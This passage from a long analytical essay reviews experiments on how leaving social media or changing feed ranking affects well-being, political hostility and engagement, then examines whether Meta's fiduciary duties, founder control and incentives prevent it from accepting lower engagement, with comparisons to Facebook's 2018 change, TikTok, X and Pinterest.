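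The effect of 0.22 is also about four times that of leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment. A sceptic would say that small trials exaggerate effects, as the seven earlier deactivation experiments seem to have done. Haidt's side could answer that removing one app is a weak test if people open another instead, and that cutting down on all social media has a larger effect. Both explanations could be true, and the worldwide trial may help to separate them because it is large and tests reducing social media use in general.

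Haidt and Rausch also compare the 0.22 with the effect of childhood maltreatment, which one study put at 0.22 for later depression and 0.25 for anxiety. But effects of the same size needn't be equally serious if they are on different outcomes. The maltreatment figures describe an increased risk of mental illness, whereas the social media figure describes people's reports of their well-being during a trial.

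The experiments provide only limited evidence on how much social media contributed to the rise in distress among young people. Between 2008 and 2022, a standard measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD. The effect of leaving Instagram at that age was about 17% as large, but Allcott and colleagues warn that this is not the share of the trend that Instagram caused, since leaving one app for five weeks is very different from growing up among people who all use it. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, under assumptions that they call relatively strong. If that estimate is roughly right, Haidt has identified a major cause, but Candice Odgers is also right that most of the rise needs another explanation.

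Haidt and Rausch themselves write that the scale of the harm suggests, "though does not prove", that social media was a major contributor. They think parents and legislators shouldn't wait for proof, and support Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media.

### Small averages and badly harmed people

Allcott and colleagues examined whether some groups gained more than others from leaving. Among the four groups of Instagram users, divided by age and sex, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users. The result for young women fits what Haidt and others had feared, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance. Differences this large between the four Instagram groups would also arise by chance about 6% of the time.

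Evidence about people who were already struggling is mixed. In the 2018 experiment, those with the worst mood at the start gained most from leaving Facebook. The much larger 2020 experiment found no clear difference in effect between people with better and worse moods, or between heavier and lighter users. The college study found more harm among vulnerable students, and its figures on diagnoses and antidepressants concern illness as well as mood.

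Even a result for a narrow group is an average. The gain of 0.111 standard deviations among young women could come entirely from one in nine of them improving by a full standard deviation. The experiment can't show whether it did, because nobody knows how a particular woman who left would have felt if she had stayed. If the harm is spread evenly, a company would have to change the product for everyone, but if it falls on one woman in nine, finding and protecting those women might be enough.

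The experiments may also have missed the people who suffer most, because anyone unwilling to give up Instagram for six weeks for $150 wasn't in the sample.

### Worse off than with what?

A deactivation experiment compares a platform with whatever people do without it. In 2020 that was mostly other apps. The researchers tracked some participants' phones and found that leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes, and practically all of it went to other apps. (Goodman and colleagues found more time moving off the phone, but their estimate for Instagram was too imprecise to rule out zero.)

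The Instagram experiment therefore roughly compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter and web browsing, so its small effect doesn't show that Instagram is nearly harmless. Suppose that, compared with time spent offline, time on Instagram lowers a woman's mood by 0.30 SD and time on the apps she would use instead lowers it by 0.26 SD. Leaving Instagram would improve her mood by 0.04 SD, which is what the experiment found. It would also have found 0.04 SD if Instagram lowered her mood by that much and the other apps did no harm. Castelo and colleagues found larger effects, of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD, in a trial where people couldn't simply switch to another app on their phones, though most of those participants also wanted to use their phones less.

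None of these comparisons isolates the effect of advertising. The social apps that people turned to also sell advertising, and most of them rank posts by predicted engagement. To test the effect of advertising, researchers would need a version of Instagram with the same users and no advertisers. If leaving that version also improved people's mood by 0.041 SD, advertising would not be to blame for the harm that the 2020 experiment measured, but if leaving made no difference, advertising could be to blame for all of it.

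## Whether ranking for engagement does harm, and what changing it costs

Nobody has built an Instagram without advertisers, but researchers can change which posts people see on a platform while keeping its users and advertisements the same. These experiments directly test two of the critics' claims, that ranking for engagement puts harmful posts in front of people and that a company would lose engagement if it stopped. Most of the researchers used browser extensions, small programs that can rearrange a web page as it loads, so they didn't need the company's permission. These extensions worked only on computers, though, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

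### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two versions of each user's feed on Twitter, now called X. For each of 806 American users, they collected the top ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the tweets and asked the user about each one.

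The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations (SD) angrier than the newest ones. If anger followed a bell curve, the typical ranked tweet would be angrier than 68 in 100 of the newest. Ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political party (0.24 SD), and people felt worse about that party after reading them (0.17 SD). The ranked feed left people slightly happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings by whether people come back.

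Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly higher than the newest tweets (by 0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the newest political tweets (by 0.18 SD).

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's, but hostility fell mainly because the feed left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, so a feed based purely on what people ask for could give them a more one-sided view of politics. Many tweets had tied scores, and when the researchers broke the ties against hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

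Participants didn't scroll through these feeds as they normally would, so the study can't show how long they would have spent on the third one. In Twitter's internal experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking than with the newest tweets first. Participants in the study also answered questions right after reading each tweet, when its effect on them was probably strongest.

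### Taking the ranking away

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for up to three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but the researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or their feelings about the other party. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) treat this result as a puzzle and suggest that ranking may have lasting effects that switching it off doesn't undo.

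In the summer of 2023, researchers paid American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

When people switched the ranking off, their engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which could be chance, and their political opinions stayed the same. Among people who switched it on, engagement rose by 0.14 SD and opinions on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They had also started to follow conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds ended up with about 60% more posts from conservative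 accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants had already spent years following accounts that the ranking suggested. But people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who don't. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and similar characteristics didn't explain the difference, though they couldn't rule out personality.

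Whether a shift to the right is a harm depends partly on one's politics, but a company's power to shift people's opinions without their asking is a concern in either direction. It is less clear that engagement-based ranking caused the shift, because a platform's owner can also favour one side deliberately. Gauthier and colleagues cite evidence that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Neither switch measurably changed people's well-being or their feelings about the two parties.

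Kalra (2025) tested a cruder change on 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, replacing some users' ranked posts with random ones. These users' exposure to toxic posts, mainly hateful ones about minorities, fell by 27%, but their use of the platform fell by 35%. Much of the fall in exposure may be because they watched less. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that some people seek out hateful posts. Random posts are a poor substitute for a ranked feed because they also replace posts that people like, such as cooking videos and cricket highlights.

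### Moving hostile posts down

A more precise method is to keep the ranking and demote only the posts thought to do harm. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on X in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. The researchers' software moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down the feed for one group, and inserted such posts at random places for another. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days, then the changed feeds for a week.

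People who saw 91% fewer of these posts became warmer towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while those who saw 23% more became cooler by 2.5 points. Piccardi and colleagues compare the improvement to reversing about three years of growing dislike between American parties. Both results were only just statistically significant, but they are more convincing together because the two groups moved in opposite directions. Anger, measured by questions in the feed, fell by 5 points in the first group and rose by 5 in the second. A survey after the experiment found no such difference, so the changes in anger probably faded quickly.

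Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect would be small, which seems too confident. The group that saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts it saw, compared with 4.96% in its control group (16% lower), and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% (38% lower). These differences could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real effect. The number of daily visits hardly differed (1.49 and 1.53), which is more reassuring for a company that sells advertisements.

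Week-long tests also can't show what happens once people get used to a new feed. Stray and colleagues followed 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. They held a competition for new ranking methods and tested three entries alongside two methods of their own. By the final survey, people had been using the new feeds for three or four months.

The table compares each feed with the platforms' normal ranking. The party gap is how much better people feel about their own party than about the other, so a negative number is an improvement. The experience score combines answers to questions about whether people made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or saw upsetting or harmful posts. A negative number there means a worse experience. The last three columns show the change in minutes as a share of average daily use.

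| Change to the feed | Party gap (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −6% | +5% | −11% |
| Move constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042 | −0.016 | −7% | +16% | −12% |
| Replace some political posts with ones that defy stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −8% | +12% | −8% |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +1% | −17% | +1% |
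| Add news from reliable outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | −7% | +6% | −2% |

The party gap shrank under all five feeds, though only the second and fifth results are unlikely to be due to chance. On average it shrank by 0.027 SD, or from about 40 points to 39 on the 100-point scale. About half of this apparently came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The researchers had ten main outcomes, so one result this strong could easily occur by chance. The evidence that people had slightly worse experiences (0.038 SD on average) is statistically stronger. Those who got extra news or surprising political posts were the least happy with their feeds, perhaps because the software had replaced posts they valued or because the news was depressing.

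Well-being didn't change. The margin of error runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations, so changing only people's computer feeds is unlikely to improve well-being as much as leaving Facebook did in the 2020 experiment (0.06 standard deviations).

Stray and colleagues conclude that companies can reduce hostility without necessarily losing engagement, since time on X went up. Their headline figures for the change in daily use are −0.37 minutes on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. These almost exactly match the figures for the first two feeds in the table, so they probably reflect only those two. A plain average of all five feeds gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Across the three platforms together, that is a loss of roughly 1–3% of people's time, depending on how one combines them.

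The increase on X may also be partly due to a chance difference between the groups. Before the feeds changed, the people who were about to get new ones spent about a minute a day more on Facebook than the comparison group, and about a minute less on X. The experiment measured the change in each group's minutes. If everyone's use drops by a third, a group that starts at 12 minutes loses 4 and a group that starts at 9 loses only 3, even if neither feed has changed. Relative to the comparison group, use would then appear to fall on Facebook and rise on X, which is the pattern Stray and colleagues found. The rise could still be real, since X's ranking may not be the most engaging one possible.

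### Hiding toxic posts, and the advertisements nobody then saw

The toxicity experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues is the most direct test of whether less harmful content means less revenue, because it also counted advertisements. The 742 participants joined in 2022, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. Software estimated what share of readers would call each post or comment rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. For 391 participants, it hid everything that scored above 30%, and other posts moved up to fill the space. This removed about 7% of what they would have seen on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and cut the average toxicity of the rest by 73%.

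| Daily outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9% | −1% (could be chance) | −7% |
| Advertisements seen | −27% | −6% (weak evidence) | Not measured |
| Clicks on advertisements | −19% | −20% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of people's own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

Hiding toxic posts on Facebook reduced the number of advertisements people saw three times as much as it reduced the time they spent there. People still had the site open, but they scrolled through about 25% fewer posts in the feed, where the advertisements are. In the revenue identity, both time per user and items seen per minute fell. An experiment that measures only time spent can therefore underestimate what a cleaner feed costs the company.

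At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand impressions, the 2.3 advertisements a day that each person no longer saw on Facebook were worth about 1.5 cents. Facebook would have needed a price about 37% higher to make up for this 27% loss. Advertisers might pay more to appear in a politer feed, but there is little sign that they would pay that much more. Twitter's advertising prices fell by more than half after Musk's takeover, when many advertisers worried about what would appear next to their brands, but by 2024 prices were higher than before the takeover. The 27% figure is uncertain, because its margin of error runs from about 17% to 36% and the researchers relied on a language model to recognise Facebook's advertisements from their text.

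People spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day in total on the three cleaned-up platforms and 1.8 more on 38 other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so most of the lost time may have gone to rivals. That would be a much higher share than Goodman and colleagues found when they paid people to use Facebook or Instagram less. People who miss the arguments on Facebook may look for them elsewhere, while those paid to stay off it may do something else entirely. But the increase on other sites could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.4 minutes, so this is only weak evidence that companies would find it easier to clean up together.

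Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed posts to another 4,120 people in a survey to find out why toxic posts hold attention. Those shown more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though this earned them nothing extra. People seemed to want somewhat more money to read further hateful posts, which suggests they disliked such posts. They didn't want extra money to read posts that only contained swearing, and found these more entertaining than the polite versions. Some of what the software hid was therefore probably harmless fun, and a company that hid only hateful posts might lose less engagement than the experiment with the software suggests.

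The fall in engagement was steady over the six weeks, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still describe a trade-off between toxicity and engagement in their May 2026 revision. Advocates of better design could reply that six weeks is too short, since YouTube took three months to recover when it demoted trashy videos. Nobody has run the toxicity experiment long enough to find out whether engagement would recover.

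### The experiments side by side

| Study | What changed | People and length | Did harm fall? | Did use fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Newest tweets, or users' own choices, instead of ranked tweets | 806, one sitting | Yes: less anger and hostility in both | Not tested; Twitter had found more use with ranking |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | Up to three months | No detectable change in attitudes | Yes |
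| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on X switched on or off | 4,965, seven weeks | No change when switched off; opinions moved right when switched on | Slightly when switched off, perhaps by chance |
| Kalra | Random posts on an Indian video platform | 8 million | 27% less exposure to toxic posts | 35% |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or up on X | 1,256, one week | Yes: more warmth to the other party, briefly less anger | No clear change |
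| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386, six months | Party gap slightly smaller; experiences slightly worse; well-being unchanged | From −17% to +16%, depending on feed and platform |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | 742, six weeks | Yes: people saw and wrote fewer toxic posts | Up to 9% of time and 27% of advertisements |

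Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt just after reading a tweet, while Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes weeks or months later. Both can be right if the ranking annoys people many times a day without changing how they vote or whom they dislike. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues fits this, because it changed the anger people reported in the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

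The experiments also tested different remedies. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps every hostile post by the accounts a person follows, so it is a weak test of whether hostile posts do harm. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all such posts from the feeds of people who saw a lot of politics. In other experiments, run with Meta in 2020, researchers showed people fewer reshared posts, or fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues report that neither change affected hostility between the parties. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that showing fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't reduce the time people spent on the platform either.

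Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues roughly agree with Stray and colleagues about the effect on time spent on Facebook, but seem to contradict them about X. The two teams share two economists. On Facebook, time fell by 9% when the software hid toxic posts and by 7% when it moved them down. On X, time fell by about 1% in 2022 and rose by 16% in 2024. But the margin of error for the 2022 estimate runs from about −10% to +7%, and Musk bought the company and changed it a great deal between the two studies.

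All these experiments are limited because the rest of the platform stayed the same, so participants' friends and the politicians they followed went on writing for the old ranking. Hiding toxic posts made people's own posts at least a quarter less toxic, so if a platform did this for everyone, there would be less toxicity to hide. The software left 27% of the original toxicity in people's feeds, which would fall to about 20% if everyone's posts became a quarter less toxic. Professional creators might change their posts more, because they need to reach people.

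The cost to the platform could also be different if everyone's feed changed. People might visit less often if their friends were posting less, or more often if the conversation became more pleasant. An experiment that changes one person's feed can't show which would happen, because everyone else's feed stays the same. Deactivation experiments can't show what would happen if everyone left for the same reason.

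### Which harms ranking causes, and the price of reducing them

Engagement-based ranking makes political feeds angrier and more hostile, at least on X, and leaves people angrier while they read. It probably makes them like the other party slightly less. Switching on X's ranking also changed some people's political opinions, although X may not rank posts for engagement alone. Most of these effects are small for each person, but they could matter for a country's politics if they applied to everyone for years.

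The evidence doesn't show that ranking lowers well-being. Gauthier and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both looked for an effect and found none. Since most of the American participants were adults reading text on computers, these results are weak evidence about a 14-year-old watching videos in bed. None of these experiments measured sleep or body image, and none tested whether ranking makes people use the apps more than they want to. Ranking does increase the time people spend. Use fell by 35% with random posts, but people must have been glad to spend much of that lost time.

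How much a company loses depends on how crudely it changes the feed. Replacing ranking with random posts could reduce use by about a third. Reordering or replacing a limited number of posts seems to reduce time spent by a few per cent on average, though the effect varies widely between platforms. Hiding toxic posts altogether cut time spent on Facebook by about a tenth and advertisements by perhaps a quarter.

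If nothing else changed, the invented platform that earns $120,000 a day would lose $3,600 a day from a 3% drop in time spent and $32,400 from a 27% drop in impressions. The 27% figure comes from 742 people, and only from their use of Facebook on computers. They spent a little under half of their Facebook time on their phones, so if they kept using it there as before, the company's overall loss from them would have been closer to 15%.

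## Whether a publicly traded company can accept less engagement

Meta could survive losing 3% or even 15% of its revenue, but the critics' last premise is that its shareholders would never let it accept such a loss. Shareholders could sue directors who neglect their interests, or sell their shares and drive down the price. Managers whose pay depends on the company's results might also refuse without being told to. Only a legal duty to shareholders would make the harm unavoidable, because a company can tolerate a low share price and change how it pays its managers.

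### What Delaware law requires

Meta is a Delaware company, so that state's courts decide what its directors owe its shareholders. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a ruling from Delaware's Court of Chancery, explains that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders. They owe no such duty to its users or employees.

The term "long-term" gives directors wide discretion. They may spend money on other people if they believe shareholders will eventually benefit, and courts rarely second-guess that belief when directors act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. Laster discusses a company that bought back retired executives' shares cheaply just before a profitable sale, which left $60 million more for the other shareholders. In his view, the directors could also lawfully have let the retirees keep their shares if they thought employees who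 saw retirees treated well would work harder.

A board could defend a gentler feed in the same way. It could argue that users would stay for more years or that the company would face fewer lawsuits, and it could cite the long experiments in which use of YouTube and Facebook fell at first and rose later. It couldn't safely announce that it expected shareholders to lose money permanently and was going ahead for the users' sake, though directors who privately felt that way would seldom need to say so.

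The duty is stricter when directors sell the company for cash. In a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, Delaware's Supreme Court held that the board had to get shareholders the best price and couldn't favour a bidder because it would protect the company's lenders. By the same logic, once Twitter's directors had decided to sell for cash in 2022, they couldn't have rejected Elon Musk's offer for a lower one from a bidder who promised a less harmful platform.

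Laster writes that directors breach their duty if they knowingly break the law, even when the profit exceeds the fine. So if a law limited autoplay, shareholders couldn't demand that Meta ignore it.

### Harm to investors' other holdings

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, wanted the courts to go further. He argued that directors owe their duty to diversified investors, and that the directors' own large holdings in Meta gave them a conflict of interest. Most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that also own shares in many other companies. Suppose a design adds $1 billion to Meta's value but costs other companies $3 billion because their employees sleep badly. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $10 million on its Meta shares and loses $30 million on the others. Mark Zuckerberg, who owns about 13.5% of Meta and has most of his wealth in it, gains about $135 million.

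Laster dismissed the claim. At that stage of a case a judge assumes the allegations are true, so he didn't decide whether Meta harms the economy. He held that directors serve shareholders only as owners of that particular company. In takeover cases, for example, Delaware courts ask whether the shareholders of the company being sold got a fair price, without considering whether they also own the buyer, although an investor who owned both would be paying herself. The courts also regard a director's large shareholding as a reason to trust her rather than as a conflict of interest.

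Laster took the underlying problem seriously, but he thought company law was the wrong way to address it. A fund that owns every firm in an industry gains when they all raise prices, so directors who served such funds might harm consumers. Companies that disliked a strict Delaware rule could also move to another state. He would leave such harms to other laws, which directors have to obey.

McRitchie's theory would have protected users only by accident. A teenager's misery would count if it reduced some company's profits, but not otherwise.

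Under the ruling, Meta can still restrict itself through its charter. Laster describes several clauses a company could adopt, including one that forbids it to profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. Meta's board would have to propose such a clause and shareholders would have to approve it, but one shareholder has enough votes to approve it alone.

### A founder whom shareholders can't dismiss

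Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), because nearly all his shares carry ten votes each and the shares the public can buy carry one. Other investors can't remove him or elect a director he opposes. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the results of the May 2026 shareholders' meeting, which show how much this control explains. The table's last column assumes that Zuckerberg cast all his votes against both proposals.

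| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 1.31 billion | 3.65 billion | 26% | 85% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 0.17 billion | 4.78 billion | 3% | 11% |

Zuckerberg outvoted most other investors on voting rights, but the proposal to tie executive pay to child safety would have failed even without his votes. The other investors may have objected to using executive pay rather than to the goal of child safety, since PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta* mentions earlier child-safety proposals that won up to 60% of the independent vote.

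Some shareholders are therefore pressing for less harm on financial grounds. The investor coalition ICCR (2026) cited a $375 million jury verdict in New Mexico and more than 2,000 pending cases in support of the pay proposal. The proposal's backers held over $800 million of Meta shares, or about 0.05% of the company.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta protects his job, but he still loses money when the share price falls. Although he takes a $1 salary and no bonus, his shares were worth about $200 billion in May 2026, when Meta was valued at about $1.5 trillion. A 1% fall in the share price costs him about $2 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he told a Los Angeles jury he had pledged "almost all" of his money to charity. The pledge might make him care less about the share price, or he might care just as much if he wants to give more away.

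Other executives have more ordinary incentives. In 2025 Christopher Cox, the chief product officer, earned about $1 million in salary, a $2.3 million bonus and shares worth about $22 million, paid out over four years. The directors set bonuses without a formula, considering revenue and "continued growth and engagement" on the apps, among other things. Progress on societal issues was one of the company's four official priorities. If the directors had cut the company's performance score by ten percentage points, Cox's bonus would have been about $200,000 smaller. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce the value of that year's shares alone by slightly more. Directors could therefore reward safety through the bonus, but a modest fall in the share price could cancel out the reward.

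### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-known case of a listed platform accepting less engagement began in December 2017, when Facebook's researchers acknowledged that too much passive scrolling can be bad for people. Nieman Lab reports that on 11 January 2018 the company announced a change to its feed, which would favour posts by friends and family over those by businesses and publishers. Facebook expected engagement to fall as a result, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The stated aim was to encourage "meaningful" interactions between people, though the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook user growth slows, and people are spending less time* (2018) pointed out that Facebook hadn't said how it would define or measure them.

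Facebook's shares fell by about 4.5% the next day. The company published no results that day, so the fall is the clearest measure of what investors thought of the new ranking.

On 31 January Facebook reported that people were spending 50 million fewer hours a day on it, a fall of about 5%. With 1.4 billion daily users, that comes to about two minutes a day each. Meta told investors that the fall came from changes to video recommendations in the last quarter of 2017, which reduced the number of viral videos it promoted. The figure therefore does not measure the effect of the new ranking introduced in January.

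Facebook's shares fell about 4% in after-hours trading, according to PYMNTS's *Facebook Traffic Stalls, Stock Gets Slammed*, and one analyst told the Los Angeles Times that the company had warned of a decline in a "fundamental" financial driver. The shares recovered the same evening. AdExchanger (2018) credits the recovery to the finance chief, who said that the average price of an advertisement had risen 43% and that the changes to the feed wouldn't do much damage to advertising revenue. Revenue was up 47% on the year before.

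Zuckerberg argued along similar lines to the advocates of better design. He expected time on Facebook to become more valuable, because people who care about something are "willing to see ads to experience it" (Fortune, 2018).

Facebook, a publicly traded company, deliberately gave up 5% of its users' time, and its shares ended the evening higher. But it did so in unusually good conditions. In the revenue identity, a 5% fall in time and a 43% rise in advertising prices leave revenue 36% higher if nothing else changes. A company with flat advertising prices would have had to report lower revenue, and investors might not have forgiven it within hours.

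The larger falls in Facebook's share price later in 2018 had other causes. In March newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. On 26 July the shares lost 19% in a day, after the finance chief warned of slower revenue growth and rising costs. He blamed exchange rates, new privacy options and the promotion of "stories", which earned less than the feed. Less time in the feed may also have contributed, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the other causes. By January 2019 the shares were about a fifth below their level before the ranking change. Fortune (2019) reported that they then rose 11% in one evening when revenue and profit beat forecasts.

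Press reports about documents that a whistleblower released in 2021 describe the new ranking less favourably. McRitchie used these reports as allegations, and Laster summarises them. According to the reports, Facebook changed the ranking after engagement fell, giving more weight to posts that people reshared. Staff wrote that this had made Facebook "an angrier place", and that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. Zuckerberg allegedly refused changes that would have reduced both the problem and engagement.

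The two accounts of the motive are compatible, since Facebook could have wanted people both to scroll less passively and to comment and share more. In effect it exchanged one kind of engagement for another, and comments and shares put the angry claim at the top of the invented feed in the first section. If the allegation about Zuckerberg is true, fear of dismissal can't explain his refusal. He may have been protecting Facebook's profits, or he may have believed that engagement showed what people valued.

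### Time targets and vetoed proposals

Zuckerberg defended that belief in February 2026, at a trial in Los Angeles over whether Instagram had harmed a young woman. He had once told Congress that Instagram's staff had no goals to increase the time people spent on the app. The woman's lawyer showed him a 2016 email about raising time spent by 12% over three years. He replied that the company used to have such goals but "we changed that", according to Good Morning America (2026). According to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, he explained the change by saying that people do more of something if it is valuable.

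Most of the documents about time spent date from 2017 or 2018, which supports him. But California Insider quotes a 2022 performance review in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Particle's *Court Docs Show Instagram Tracked Rising Use, Prioritized Teens*, a summary of news reports, describes later "milestones" for average daily use that rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. A milestone may be a forecast rather than a target, but employees who know their boss measures success by time spent have much the same incentive as employees with a formal goal.

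The interest in teenagers also looks like a long-term strategy rather than a response to quarterly results. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg grilled on Meta’s targeting of teenagers in social media addiction trial* describes a 2018 presentation in which staff wrote that, to "win big with teens", Instagram had to attract them "as tweens". Children of 11 or 12 bring in little advertising money this quarter, and Instagram's rules don't allow them to join. A patient owner could want them as future users even more than an impatient one. (Zuckerberg said that the lawyer was mischaracterising the company's discussions, which had included versions of its services that children could use safely.)

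Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes how the family's lawyers tried to show that Zuckerberg had made the big decisions himself. Lee (2026) reported that jurors in New Mexico later watched his recorded testimony about what the company had learned from its research on young users' bad experiences and how it had responded. Massachusetts alleged in a 2023 complaint that he vetoed a plan in 2020 to ban Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, although senior staff supported the ban. He reportedly wrote that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm.

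Lawyers choose the most damaging documents they can find, so these examples don't show how often Meta rejected or accepted safety proposals. They do suggest that a rejection could be its founder's own decision.

### TikTok and X under private owners

TikTok suggests that the stock market is not the main problem, because its owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, is privately held and the platform does not seem milder than its publicly traded rivals. ByteDance built the endless feed of short videos that Meta later copied as Reels. In the Harris Poll survey described earlier, young Americans regretted TikTok's invention more than Instagram's.

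Since January 2026 a joint venture has been responsible for the data and algorithm of TikTok's American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance holds just under 20%. Nobody has yet shown that the new owners made the feed gentler or harsher. ByteDance is also an imperfect comparison with publicly traded companies because it has always had outside investors who want it to grow. But it never had to report quarterly results to the public, and it still produced the design other companies felt they had to match.

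Twitter allows a comparison within one platform, because Musk took it off the stock market in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He said he wanted X to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", which is close to what advocates of better design recommend. Yet in the experiments on X in 2023 and 2024, described earlier, its ranking still raised engagement and people's feeds still contained many hostile political posts.

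Nobody ran the same experiment before and after the sale, so X may have been somewhat better or worse than Twitter. Private ownership didn't end engagement-based ranking, but it let Musk make decisions that drove advertisers away. A board answerable to public shareholders might have dismissed a chief executive for that. He used this freedom mainly to loosen the platform's rules on speech. He had also borrowed about $13 billion to buy the company, so he had lenders to pay even without public shareholders.

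### Pinterest

Pinterest, where people collect pictures of things such as kitchens and clothes, is the best evidence that a publicly traded company can accept less engagement. It has been publicly traded since 2019 and earns nearly all its money from advertising. Bill Ready, its chief executive since 2022, says it ranks content by viewing time and by other signals, such as what people save for later, survey answers and quality ratings. Pinterest banned weight-loss advertisements in 2021 and made the accounts of users under 16 private in 2023.

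These changes didn't stop Pinterest from growing. Its revenue rose about 51%, from $2.80 billion in 2022 to $4.22 billion in 2025, while Meta's rose about 72%. Pinterest also had pressure to increase profits during this period, since Elliott, an investment firm known for pressing companies to do so, gained a seat on its board in 2022. The revenue totals can't show whether Pinterest would have grown faster or more slowly with a more compulsive feed.

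Pinterest's business also means that it loses less revenue by accepting less engagement. Someone planning a kitchen is valuable to advertisers even if she visits for only five minutes, because she is about to spend money. In the revenue identity, a high price per impression can make up for less time. A platform whose users come to pass the time can't easily charge such a high price.

Little independent evidence shows that Pinterest does less harm, and none of the outside experiments in earlier sections tested it. Saving a picture is also a form of engagement. Pinterest's history shows that a platform about hobbies can be dangerous. In 2022 a British coroner found that material on social media, including Pinterest and Instagram, had contributed to the 2017 death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Pinterest had sent her emails recommending pictures about depression, and one of its executives told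 the inquest that the site hadn't been safe when she used it. Her death came before the changes Ready describes, but nobody outside the company has measured how much those changes helped.

### What a stock-market listing adds

A rough calculation separates the effect of being publicly traded from the effect of relying on advertising. In 2025 Meta made an operating profit of $83.3 billion on revenue of $201 billion. If a gentler feed cut revenue by 3% and costs stayed the same, profit would fall by $6 billion, or about 7%. If investors still valued each dollar of profit as before, Meta's market value would also fall by about 7%, or roughly $109 billion, and Zuckerberg would bear about $15 billion of that loss.

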